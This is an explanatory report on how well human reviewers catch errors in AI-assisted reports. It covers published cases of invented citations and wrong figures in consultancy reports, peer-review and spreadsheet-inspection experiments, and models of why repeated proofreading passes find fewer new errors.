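# Human checking of AI-written reports: how many errors it finds and how to find more

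## What counts as verifying a report

Verifying a report means testing its claims against something outside it: the source behind a footnote, the dataset behind a figure, a fresh calculation, or a specialist's knowledge of the field. Verification is needed more now because AI systems help draft much of the analysis that organisations buy and use. The Management Consultancies Association, a trade body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, surveyed its member firms at the start of 2026. Raconteur reports that 76% of them use AI for research and gathering information, and about two thirds use it to produce written content.

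The usual safeguard is to have a person check the draft before a decision rests on it, but what that person does varies a good deal. Proofreading checks spelling, grammar and layout. Editing improves the wording and order, and makes the terms consistent. Formal sign-off records that somebody with authority accepts the document. A reviewer can do all of these carefully without opening any of the sources, and a fluent AI draft gives a proofreader very little to correct. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Deloitte's 2026 study of university mergers for the government of Western Australia. The firm disclosed that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still went out with wrong cost totals and references to sources that do not exist, and proofreading is not designed to find either kind of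 error.

An error here is any statement, figure, citation, inference or omission that the report's owner would correct if somebody pointed it out. This excludes matters of taste and includes errors introduced by either a person or a machine. The catch rate is the share of a report's errors that a reviewer or method finds. A false alarm is something a reviewer wrongly flags as an error. An escaped error is one that remains when somebody uses the report.

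Suppose a report contains 40 errors, and a reviewer flags 25 passages, 20 of which are wrong. The catch rate is 20/40, or 50%, and the other five flags are false alarms. If the owner fixes the 20 errors found, another 20 remain. False alarms waste time, and an owner who acts on one may replace a true statement with a false one. The harder problem is that in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a report contains, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer found half of them or nearly all.

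### Six kinds of error

Whether a reviewer can find an error with only the report in hand depends mostly on what kind of error it is.

An invented source is a citation to something that does not exist. PwC's Middle East business cited an academic paper on air quality in Riyadh, but The Irish Times reported that there was no trace of it in the named journal or the named authors' work. Reading the text will almost never reveal an invented source, because its title, journal and year can all be plausible. Occasionally there is a clue, such as the tracking tag naming ChatGPT in the link of another PwC footnote. That tag shows where somebody got the link, but a link from a chatbot can still lead to a real page.

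A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because a reviewer who only confirms that the source exists will pass it. One of the PwC reports drew on a survey in which 70% of Middle Eastern chief executives expected generative AI to affect their business significantly, but the footnote led to a real media article that does not mention the survey. A reviewer can find this mismatch only by opening the article and looking for the claim.

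Readers also miss most wrong or outdated figures if they only read the report. A report by the consultancy Accenture ranked Ghana 47th in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI. According to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS, the index's own report ranks it 141st. The number 47th doesn't look wrong by itself. A reader who knows the subject may still notice an implausible number, and sometimes the text contradicts itself. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at Ooredoo Qatar, points to an EY Canada report whose summary valued the whole market in loyalty points at over US$200bn, with 30–50% of the points unused. Later pages valued the unused points alone at over US$200bn. A reader who compared the two passages could tell that at least one was wrong, but not which.

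A reader can find a faulty calculation from the text alone by redoing it, provided the report prints the inputs. The Western Australian study listed costs of A$514m and A$145m for one merger option and gave the total as A$399m instead of A$659m. For another option, it gave the total of A$396m and A$116m as A$823m instead of A$512m. *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, UA.News' summary of the Guardian's reporting, provides these figures. The first total is A$260m too low and the second A$311m too high, so they do not look like the same slip repeated. Reading won't reveal this kind of error either if the inputs are in a spreadsheet that the reviewer never receives.

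An inference can be invalid even if every cited fact is correct. Suppose a report shows that hospitals that bought a scheduling tool have shorter waiting times than hospitals that didn't, and concludes that the tool shortened them. The hospitals that bought it may have been better funded, and the funding may explain the difference. Looking up the sources would not reveal this error, but careful reading can, because the evidence and the conclusion are both in the report. The reviewer has to reconstruct the argument, which takes longer than following it.

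Nothing on the page shows that something has been left out, so to find an omission a reader needs to start with an idea of what the report should include. A merger study might leave out redundancy pay, for example, and still read smoothly. In a smaller, documented case, Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, added a statement that it had used AI to edit a set of curriculum papers only after an outside academic reported errors in them (HeadTopics, *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error*).

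Ghani thinks the big firms almost certainly did some review of their faulty reports before publishing them. He suggests that reviewers missed the errors because they trusted the AI's output too readily, and because conventional review looks for the mistakes people make, such as misjudgement, incorrectly extracted data and bad arithmetic. This is a guess about what happened inside the firms, but a sensible one, since a reviewer of human work could usually assume that whoever wrote a footnote had at least seen the source.

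### Published cases

The best documented case is Deloitte's A$440,000 review of the IT system that automates penalties for Australian welfare recipients. Deloitte wrote it for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. The report also quoted a Federal Court judgment, but the court never wrote the quoted passage. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte told the government it had used ChatGPT and another tool, MyAssist, to summarise the court proceedings and to complete and format citations. The firm called these "publishing-related tasks". People tend to regard such work as clerical, so it may well get less scrutiny.

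The department replaced the report in October. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) reports that the new version omits more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and has a rewritten reference list. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The corrected version also needed correcting, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the official page for the report, records a further update on 3 February 2026.

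Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee. The Finance Department gave that figure at a Senate hearing, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The department also admitted at the hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media. iAfrica, in an article on fabricated citations in government documents, gives the refund as $290,000 out of $440,000. Newsday (2025) shows that those two numbers are the same contract price in US and Australian dollars, so iAfrica's refund figure seems to be an error that was missed before publication.

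Deloitte's other 2025 case was a 526-page health workforce plan that cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6m. A local news outlet, the Independent, found that the plan cited made-up papers, some of them attributed to real researchers. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, gives the example of Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor listed as an author of a paper that does not exist. She had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte later reissued the plan with corrected citations, and iAfrica reports that the government's tender terms now require bidders to disclose any planned use of AI.

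Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with spotting the first errors in Deloitte's study for the Western Australian government. The invented references surfaced in a post on Reddit. Deloitte called them minor, and the government told the firm to fix the study and reissue it. Guardian Australia then checked the appendix and found totals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, which had gone unnoticed when the government ordered the correction. By late November the government had suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months and was demanding back the full A$166,000 fee, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

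The flaws in KPMG's report on AI agents came to light partly because the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, among others, said its case studies of how they use AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, had also identified the flaws. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* says KPMG took the report off some websites once it heard of the flaws. The table compares this case with the others.

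| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | What followed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency: two threat reports, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect in one of them | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German public institution | ENISA admitted the faults | iAfrica |
| South Africa: draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | Civil rights group Article One; News24 reported fictitious journals | Government withdrew the draft | iAfrica |
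| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, muddled authors and journals | Washington Post found traces of ChatGPT in links | Revised version within hours | iAfrica |
| EY Canada: study of loyalty-scheme fraud, 2025 | 16 of 27 citations to nonexistent sources, 4 more doubtful | GPTZero | EY recalled it in May 2026 | Raconteur, Ghani |
| KPMG International: report on AI agents, 2025 | False case studies | GPTZero; organisations named in it | KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 | Constantin |
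| PwC Middle East: four reports over two years | Invented, dead and irrelevant citations | GPTZero, verified by the Financial Times | PwC is updating some citations | The Irish Times |
| Accenture and IE University: report on AI in Africa, 2025 | 15 of 89 sources rejected | GPTZero | Accenture is correcting and reissuing it | Dagens PS |
| Education Scotland: curriculum papers | About 20 invented references, an impossible pupil figure | A lecturer at the University of Edinburgh | Agency updated the papers | HeadTopics |

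Almost everyone in the third column is an outsider, and most of them found the errors by looking up citations, which takes patience more than access. Outsiders can check a footnote but can rarely test a model or notice a missing cost, so these cases probably over-represent invented sources and under-represent bad inferences and omissions. GPTZero accounts for half the rows and has a commercial interest in finding errors. However, the Financial Times verified its findings on PwC, and TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* quotes GPTZero as saying that a person checked every source its software flagged at Accenture. Accenture blames human mistakes and denies that AI produced the errors, but the Ghana figure in its report is wrong whether a person or AI produced it.

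Deloitte said much the same thing in Australia, Canada and Western Australia, which was that the errors did not change its findings. In each case the assurance came from Deloitte itself, which had the most to lose if the findings were wrong. The claim could be true of the Australian review. According to a letter released by the Department of Finance, that job was an in-depth examination of computer code against legislation and policy, which need not rely heavily on academic papers. The defence is weaker in Newfoundland, where the Independent found that Deloitte had drawn on made-up papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. In Western Australia, Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, said the scale of the errors might call for a new report or a full manual review.

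These cases show that errors get through, including in expensive reports by firms with stated quality controls, but they can't show how often. The share of bad citations ranges from about 5% in the ENISA report to 59% at EY Canada, and averaging such figures would be meaningless because people publicised these documents for being bad. A report whose reviewer caught the invented references never becomes news, as Dagens PS acknowledges of its own list of cases, and neither does a faulty report that nobody outside checked.

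Systematic scans can at least give an error rate, because they also count the papers without errors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Columbia University study of papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, found fabricated references in one in 277 papers in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. But the study covers only one kind of error in research papers, and it counts only the errors that got through. Nobody recorded how many invented references authors, editors and peer reviewers had already removed, so the study can't give a catch rate. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing what errors a document contains before the reviewer opens it, which is why the measured catch rates come from experiments.

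## How many errors one careful reading finds

Researchers usually measure a catch rate by planting errors in a document and counting how many each reader reports. The best-known experiments of this kind tested peer reviewers, the outside specialists who assess a paper before a journal publishes it.

### Journal reviewers

In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and sent the altered version to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

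Baxt and colleagues published a similar test the same year. They sent an invented manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to all 262 reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, and about 200 replied. Those reviewers found about a third of the major errors and under a quarter of the minor ones. Roughly two thirds missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

The largest of these trials also took place at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited about 600 reviewers and sent them three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29–33% of those planted. Reviewers who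 dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group, and the slight rise need not mean that practice helped.

The reviewers did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing. Houghton also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for major errors in the first paper, so a reviewer could be well above average and still miss half of them. In a report with 40 errors, a reviewer who catches 30% would find 12 and miss 28.

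These figures may understate how many errors reviewers can find. A journal reviewer's main job is to advise the editor whether to publish, so a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop there. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have done this. But early stopping can't explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and they found fewer than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments that can undermine the whole result, compared with under 40% of the others.

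Haste doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. According to the 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper and trained reviewers 116.9 minutes. Most organisations would consider nearly two hours on one paper a careful reading.

Schroter and colleagues ran their trial mainly to test whether training helps. After the first paper, they gave one group a full-day workshop and another a self-teaching package, while a control group got nothing. The second paper contained nine major errors. The self-taught reviewers found 3.14 of them on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13, so training helped reviewers find about one more error.

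About six months later the trained groups were still slightly ahead, at 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each reviewer's starting score and the number of comparisons made. The meta-analysis pooled this trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback, and found no effect on the quality of reviews. Its estimate is imprecise because the trials' results differed, and it measures review quality rather than the number of errors found. Even so, an organisation that sends its staff on a one-day checking course should expect a small gain that may not last.

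Training may have had more effect on whether reviewers recommended rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught reviewers and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained control group. About a quarter of the control group therefore did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors.

### Wrong numbers in a published paper

Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than the errors in ordinary documents, because a researcher chooses them. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by using a real published paper about stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The paper contained 39 known discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. Some were impossible percentages, such as 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, in which each patient is 0.5%. Others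 were arithmetic errors. One measurement fell from 1546 to 1539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the paper's tables and figures. On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Only 18% found the discrepancy that was noticed most often.

This is far below the rates for journal reviewers, and there are good reasons not to treat it as typical. Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. The scoring was also generous. If a reader pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table, the researchers credited them with all the discrepancies of that type in that table.

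One reader found 26 of the 39 errors, so it was possible to find two thirds of them. But even the researchers, who had studied the paper at length beforehand, knew of only 37 until their readers found the other two. The paper had also passed peer review, and then a second statistical review after critics complained about it.

An organisation checking a consultant's report should take this result seriously, because the errors closely resemble the wrong cost totals in Deloitte's study for Western Australia. Cole's readers even had the advantage of knowing they were looking for numbers that didn't fit.

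### Spreadsheets and program code

Reviewers do much better on small spreadsheets. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. He borrowed the procedure from code inspection, in which programmers systematically search software for faults, and took steps to stop the students from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight. Panko's later tally of eight laboratory experiments, with 982 participants, also came to 63%.

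The spreadsheet in the 1999 experiment had only about 20 unique formulas, and the students took about 45 minutes to inspect it, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls in financial reporting. That is more than two minutes per formula. At the same pace, a report with 300 claims would take over 11 hours to check, far longer than a manager usually sets aside to read a draft. Checking a spreadsheet is also a better-defined task than reviewing an analysis. A formula either does what the spreadsheet requires or it doesn't, while a reviewer of an analysis often has to decide what would count as an error before looking for one. A catch rate of 63% is therefore closer to a best case for one reader than to a typical result.

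Panko's students then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83% of the errors. If each student had found a random 63% of the errors, three together would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer because some errors are hard for almost everybody to spot, so the students tended to miss the same ones.

The discussion itself seems to have added very little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) describes an experiment in which students worked alone. The researchers then combined the results of every possible group of three and got an average of 81%, almost the same as Panko's figure. Panko's groups also gained only by pooling errors that their members had already found separately. Most of the gain was in the types of error that individuals had the most trouble with.

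Software inspection has a longer record than spreadsheet inspection, because companies have kept figures on tens of thousands of inspections. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that teams usually find 60–80% of the errors in a section of code, and estimates that one person would find 20–40%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which applies research on human error to spreadsheets, gives a range of 50–60% for individuals. The lower range is inferred from team data, and the higher one covers spreadsheets as well as software, so neither directly measures how many errors one programmer finds when reading code. By either range, one person misses at least 40% of the errors.

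Experience made little difference to how many errors people found in two experiments. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which individuals found 56% of the errors on average. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than people without that experience. Cole and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of papers a reader had published and the number of discrepancies they noticed (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match). Expertise presumably matters more for errors of substance, such as an implausible market size, but neither experiment tested that.

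### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Reading speed is the factor a manager can most easily control. Software inspectors find fewer errors when they read faster, and *Thinking is Bad* recommends limiting an inspection to about two hours and 200 lines of code, or fewer than two lines a minute. In Cole's experiment, people who spent longer on the paper found more errors, but the correlation was only 0.22.

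Neither finding proves that slowing a reader down would help that reader catch more errors. Careful people may choose to read slowly, and inspectors may go quickly through code that looks simple. Settling the question would require an experiment that assigns reading speeds at random. It is safer to use speed as a warning sign. A reviewer who approves 60 dense pages in half an hour has spent 30 seconds on each, and can't have recalculated much.

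The kind of error matters at least as much. A misspelling like "teh" stands out because it isn't a word. "Casual" in place of "causal" is harder to see because it is a correctly spelled word that looks almost the same, and a basic spellchecker will accept it. Wrong numbers, such as Accenture's ranking for Ghana, are harder to see for a similar reason. Complexity also makes errors harder to find. Panko's students were less successful at finding errors in longer formulas. The BMJ reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors to do with the context of the study, and Schroter and colleagues conclude that editors should not assume reviewers will detect most major errors.

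Omissions are even harder to find. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies are largely omissions of information that readers need to judge the trial. Medical reviewers have published lists of what a trial report should contain. Reviewers of a policy analysis or a market study usually have no such list, and might well find less than a fifth. They would probably find an even smaller share of invented sources, because reading alone almost never exposes them.

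Attention also declines over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in single steps and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the next. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman showed that people get worse at telling signals from non-signals as a watch goes on when events arrive quickly and the watcher also has to compare each one with something held in memory.

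These were watchkeeping tasks, so Mackworth's percentages don't apply to reading a report. His watchers could not slow the pointer down or look again at a step they had missed, whereas a reader can slow down and reread. The memory condition is closer to real reviewing. For example, to notice that EY Canada's report gave two incompatible values for the loyalty-points market, a reader had to remember the figure in the summary when they reached the later pages. A tired reader probably does this less well, but the size of the effect is unknown. An organisation could measure it by planting equally difficult errors near the beginning and end of a long document and changing the order of the chapters for half of the reviewers.

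Rarity has a similar effect in visual search. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that there is nothing to find. In a study published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

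The planted-error trials used unusually bad documents. Schroter and colleagues say that BMJ reviewers would not normally receive papers of such poor quality. If readers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, catch rates on ordinary documents could be lower than the trials suggest, and a reviewer who has approved a long run of good reports would be more likely to miss an error in the next one.

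Rarity probably lowers the catch rate in reading too, but there is no good basis for assuming that it quadruples the misses, as it did with the pictures. Someone searching a picture makes one quick decision about whether a target is there, while someone reviewing a report weighs many different claims, some of which take several minutes to check. Cole's readers also missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in front of them, so errors can be hard to find even when they are common.

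### Why fluent readers miss errors

Skilled readers use context to anticipate what is coming, and they check the words on the page only roughly against that expectation. This lets them read fast and usually does no harm, but it also means they can take in the word or meaning that should be on the page instead of the one that is. Somebody who expects a sentence about causal effects will often read "casual" as "causal" without noticing.

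Readers can miss a wrong fact as easily as a wrong word when it fits what they expect. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the Ark and the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain something wrong. Moses fits the sentence well enough because he comes from the same part of the Bible. Similarly, a reader can miss a wrong agency or year in a report despite knowing the right one, as long as the wrong one belongs to the same subject.

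Reviewers who know the subject can still miss errors. Experts can recognise errors that novices can't, but they also have stronger expectations about what a competent report will say, so they may read what they expect instead of what is written. The experiments on reviewers' experience are compatible with these two effects partly cancelling out, though they were not designed to separate them.

Asking people to look for errors doesn't necessarily change how they read. When asked afterwards what they had been doing, many of Cole's readers said they had been looking for possible conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, which is how people normally read a medical paper. The instructions had told all 260 readers to check the tables for discrepancies, but only 78 described doing so in both of the first two tables.

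A more specific instruction might work better because it gives the reviewer something to do besides reading. Reviewers told to "check the tables" can still read them in the usual way. If they are told to "add up each column and write down your total before looking at the printed one", they have to do the calculation themselves and can then compare their total with the report's.

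## Why each further reading finds fewer new errors

If one careful reading misses half the errors, a second usually finds some of them. A third finds fewer, and by the fifth the reviewer may mark almost nothing. The report may then be nearly free of errors, but reviewers also get these results when dozens of errors remain and are hard to find.

### If every error were equally easy to find

A pass is one complete reading by one reviewer, and its yield is the number of new errors it finds. The simplest model starts with N errors and assumes that every pass has the same probability p, called the detection probability, of finding each remaining error. It also assumes that the owner corrects the errors found in each pass before the next one begins, and that these corrections introduce no new errors.

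Suppose a report contains N errors and each pass has probability p of finding each remaining error. On average, the first pass finds Np errors and leaves N(1 − p). The second finds a share p of those, or Np(1 − p), and leaves N(1 − p)². In general, pass k finds Np(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ errors and leaves N(1 − p)ᵏ. If N is 100 and p is 0.5, the first four passes find 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 errors, and 6.25 remain.

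In this model, the reviewer finds the same fraction, p, of the remaining errors on every pass, so later passes find fewer only because fewer remain. The counts from two passes are therefore enough to calculate p and the total number of errors. Each pass finds 1 − p times as many errors as the one before, so if the first finds 50 and the second finds 25, p is 0.5. Dividing 50 by p gives 100 errors in total, of which 25 remain after two passes.

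### When some errors are harder than others

The experiments on spreadsheets and journal papers show that some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors are easy to find, such as misspellings and repeated words, and a pass has a 0.7 chance of finding each one. The other 40 are hard to find, such as wrong figures that look plausible, and a pass has only a 0.1 chance of finding each one. The table shows the average results of five passes, rounded.

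| Pass | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | Yield | Share of remaining errors found | Errors left | Hard errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 | 46% | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 | 30% | 37.8 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 19% | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 13% | 26.7 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 11% | 23.8 | 23.6 |

The first pass finds 46 errors and the fifth finds 3, a fall of 94%. The number of errors left after each pass falls by only 56%, from 54 to about 24, and nearly all of the remaining errors are hard to find. The reviewer is as attentive on the fifth pass as on the first, but the early passes have removed most of the errors this reviewer is good at finding.

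Suppose the owner applies the simple model to the first two yields, 46 and 16.2. The second yield is 35% of the first, so the owner estimates that p is 0.65 and that there were 71 errors in total. The two passes have found 62, so the owner would conclude that 9 are left, when there are actually 38.

The owner would probably not notice the mistake after a third pass. The simple model predicts a yield of 5.7 errors and the true average is 7.0, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap is clearer by the fifth pass, when the model predicts 0.7 and the average is 3.0. By then the owner would expect less than half an error to remain, but the report would still contain 24.

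The number of errors a reviewer finds in one reading is a poor guide to how many are present, because on average it equals the number present multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. A reviewer could find three errors in a report with four easy errors or in one with 30 hard ones. Even finding none is weak evidence that none remain. If 10 hard errors remain, each with a 0.1 chance of detection, a reviewer will miss all of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

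Repeating the same kind of reading also removes hard errors slowly. After the fifth pass, halving the 24 that remain would take about seven more passes, and reducing them to one would take about 30 more. A different method that caught 80% of the hard errors would remove 19 of the 24 in one pass.

### Why assuming one detection probability understates what is left

The 60/40 split is invented, but the direction of the mistake does not depend on it, as Tierney (1983) proved in a letter titled *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*. He was responding to Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky, who had used a constant p to calculate the cheapest number of readings. Tierney objected that most readers will notice "adn" far more easily than a misspelling in the German title of a mathematics journal. Wrong cross-references to equations are harder to spot than most misspellings.

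If the detection probability p differs between errors, the expected share of errors that survive k passes is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ across all the errors. A model that assumes a constant p uses (1 − average p)ᵏ instead. The two are equal for one pass. For two or more passes, a graph of (1 − p)ᵏ against p curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the values on such a curve is larger than the value at the average p, unless every error has the same p. The constant model therefore understates the expected number of errors left after two or more passes when p varies.

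After two passes, assuming a constant p understates the share of errors left by the variance of p, which measures how widely the detection probabilities are spread. This is because the average of (1 − p)² equals (1 − average p)² plus the variance. In the 60/40 example, the average p is 0.46 and the variance is 0.0864. A constant p of 0.46 would leave 29.2 of the 100 errors after two passes, and the variance adds 8.6, which gives the 37.8 in the table. After five passes, a constant p would leave 4.6 errors, compared with 23.8 in the example.

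This calculation favors the constant model by using the true average detection probability. Tierney warns that somebody who doesn't know the true average is likely to overestimate it and underestimate the number of errors. The owner in the example did both, inferring an average of 0.65 instead of 0.46, and 71 errors instead of 100.

To see how large the understatement could be, Tierney let p follow a beta distribution, which is often used for quantities between 0 and 1. Each ratio in the table below is the true expected number of remaining errors divided by the number that the constant model predicts. The standard deviations printed in his paper, 0.05 and 0.025, do not match the beta parameters printed beside them, but the ratios do, so the table gives the standard deviations that those parameters imply.

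| Average p | Standard deviation of p, recalculated | Ratio after 2 passes | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 2.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 2.24 | 4.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 3.96 | 11.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 6.10 | 22.05 |

Tierney drew attention to the last figure, an underestimate by a factor of 22. If the average p were 0.9 and the standard deviation really were 0.05, the ratio after four passes would be about 3.2. This does not affect the proof, but the largest ratios require a wider spread of difficulty than the paper suggests. Tierney also accepted that the beta distribution may not fit well when the average p is close to 1.

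A ratio of 22 need not mean that many errors remain. If a report has 100 errors and the average p is 0.9, the constant model predicts 0.01 remaining errors after four passes, and the true figure is 0.22. Most owners would be happy with either figure. In the 60/40 example, the ratio after four passes is only about 3.1, but the constant model understates the remaining errors by 18. Understatement does more harm when detection probabilities are low, and the catch rates of journal reviewers suggest that they usually are low for errors of substance.

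Tierney suggests sorting errors into types with roughly the same p and keeping a separate count for each. In the example, the number of easy errors found would fall from 42 on the first pass to 12.6 on the second, while the number of hard ones would fall only from 4 to 3.6. Real counts that small are too noisy for a formula. But if every pass finds another three or four wrong figures, many more probably remain, however quickly the total number of errors found is falling. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) extends the cost-based rules beyond a single p, to misprints that differ from one another.

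### What happens when people keep reading the same text

Yields fall in practice too. *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) describes an experiment in which 31 teams inspected a software requirements document twice, with the defects they had already found removed before the second inspection. Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001) report that the second inspection brought significantly smaller benefits than the first but was still worth its cost for most teams, even on conservative assumptions. A lower yield is therefore no reason to skip a second reading, though the experiment doesn't show how yields change over many readings.

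The best record of what repeated readings find comes from volunteers who correct old books. At Distributed Proofreaders, software converts scanned pages into text, and volunteers correct the text one page at a time, in three proofreading rounds and two formatting rounds (Distributed Proofreaders, 2026). They have an advantage over most people who review reports, because the scan shows exactly what the text should say.

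Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a wiki page by volunteers, compares successive versions of 284 books from January 2008. In the median book, the first round of proofreading changed about 3% of the words. The second and third rounds, which used volunteers who had qualified for them, changed about 0.4% and about 0.16%. If the share had fallen as steeply after the second round as it did after the first, the third round would have changed only about 0.05% of the words, a third of the actual figure.

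We would expect this slower fall if readers catch the easy errors first, but these figures can't prove that they do. The figures count every changed word, even if the original word was correct. The first round also removes many errors introduced by the scanning software, which makes the first drop look steeper.

Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Tests* gives a smaller count, covering 3,462 pages. The second round caught errors that the first had missed on 25.1% of the pages, the third caught earlier misses on 11.6%, and the first formatting round did so on 6.3%. One volunteer noticed that the figure roughly halved each time. Since a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one, he suggested that the number of errors found in a round might be a good estimate of the number remaining. That would be correct if p were constant at 0.5, but in the 60/40 example the fifth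 pass finds three errors and leaves 24.

Another volunteer examined 1,241 pages that had been through at least two rounds and counted 100 significant errors, or one every 12 pages. The rate varied between batches, from one error in 66 pages to one in fewer than six. The batch of French books had the most errors per page, largely because of accented letters and old spellings. More than 99.99% of the characters were correct, but a reader would still find an error every few pages in some books.

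Around 2008, the volunteers also tried repeating the same round. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Perpetual P1* describes the experiment, in which each book was to go through the first round ten times. That round is open to beginners, so the readers did not become more qualified as the text improved. The first book to finish was *The Planet Strappers*, which has about 150 pages. The volunteers counted what they called real errors separately from changes to hyphens, dashes and ellipses.

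| Round | Real errors | Of which misprints in the printed book | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | no figure | no figure |
| 2 | 55 | no figure | 1.30% |
| 3 | 8 | no figure | 0.49% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.16% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.29% |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.60% |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 0.76% |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.37% |

The first three rounds clearly found most of the errors. Later rounds found 5, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 errors, excluding misprints in the printed book. These later counts have question marks in the original log, so small differences between them mean little.

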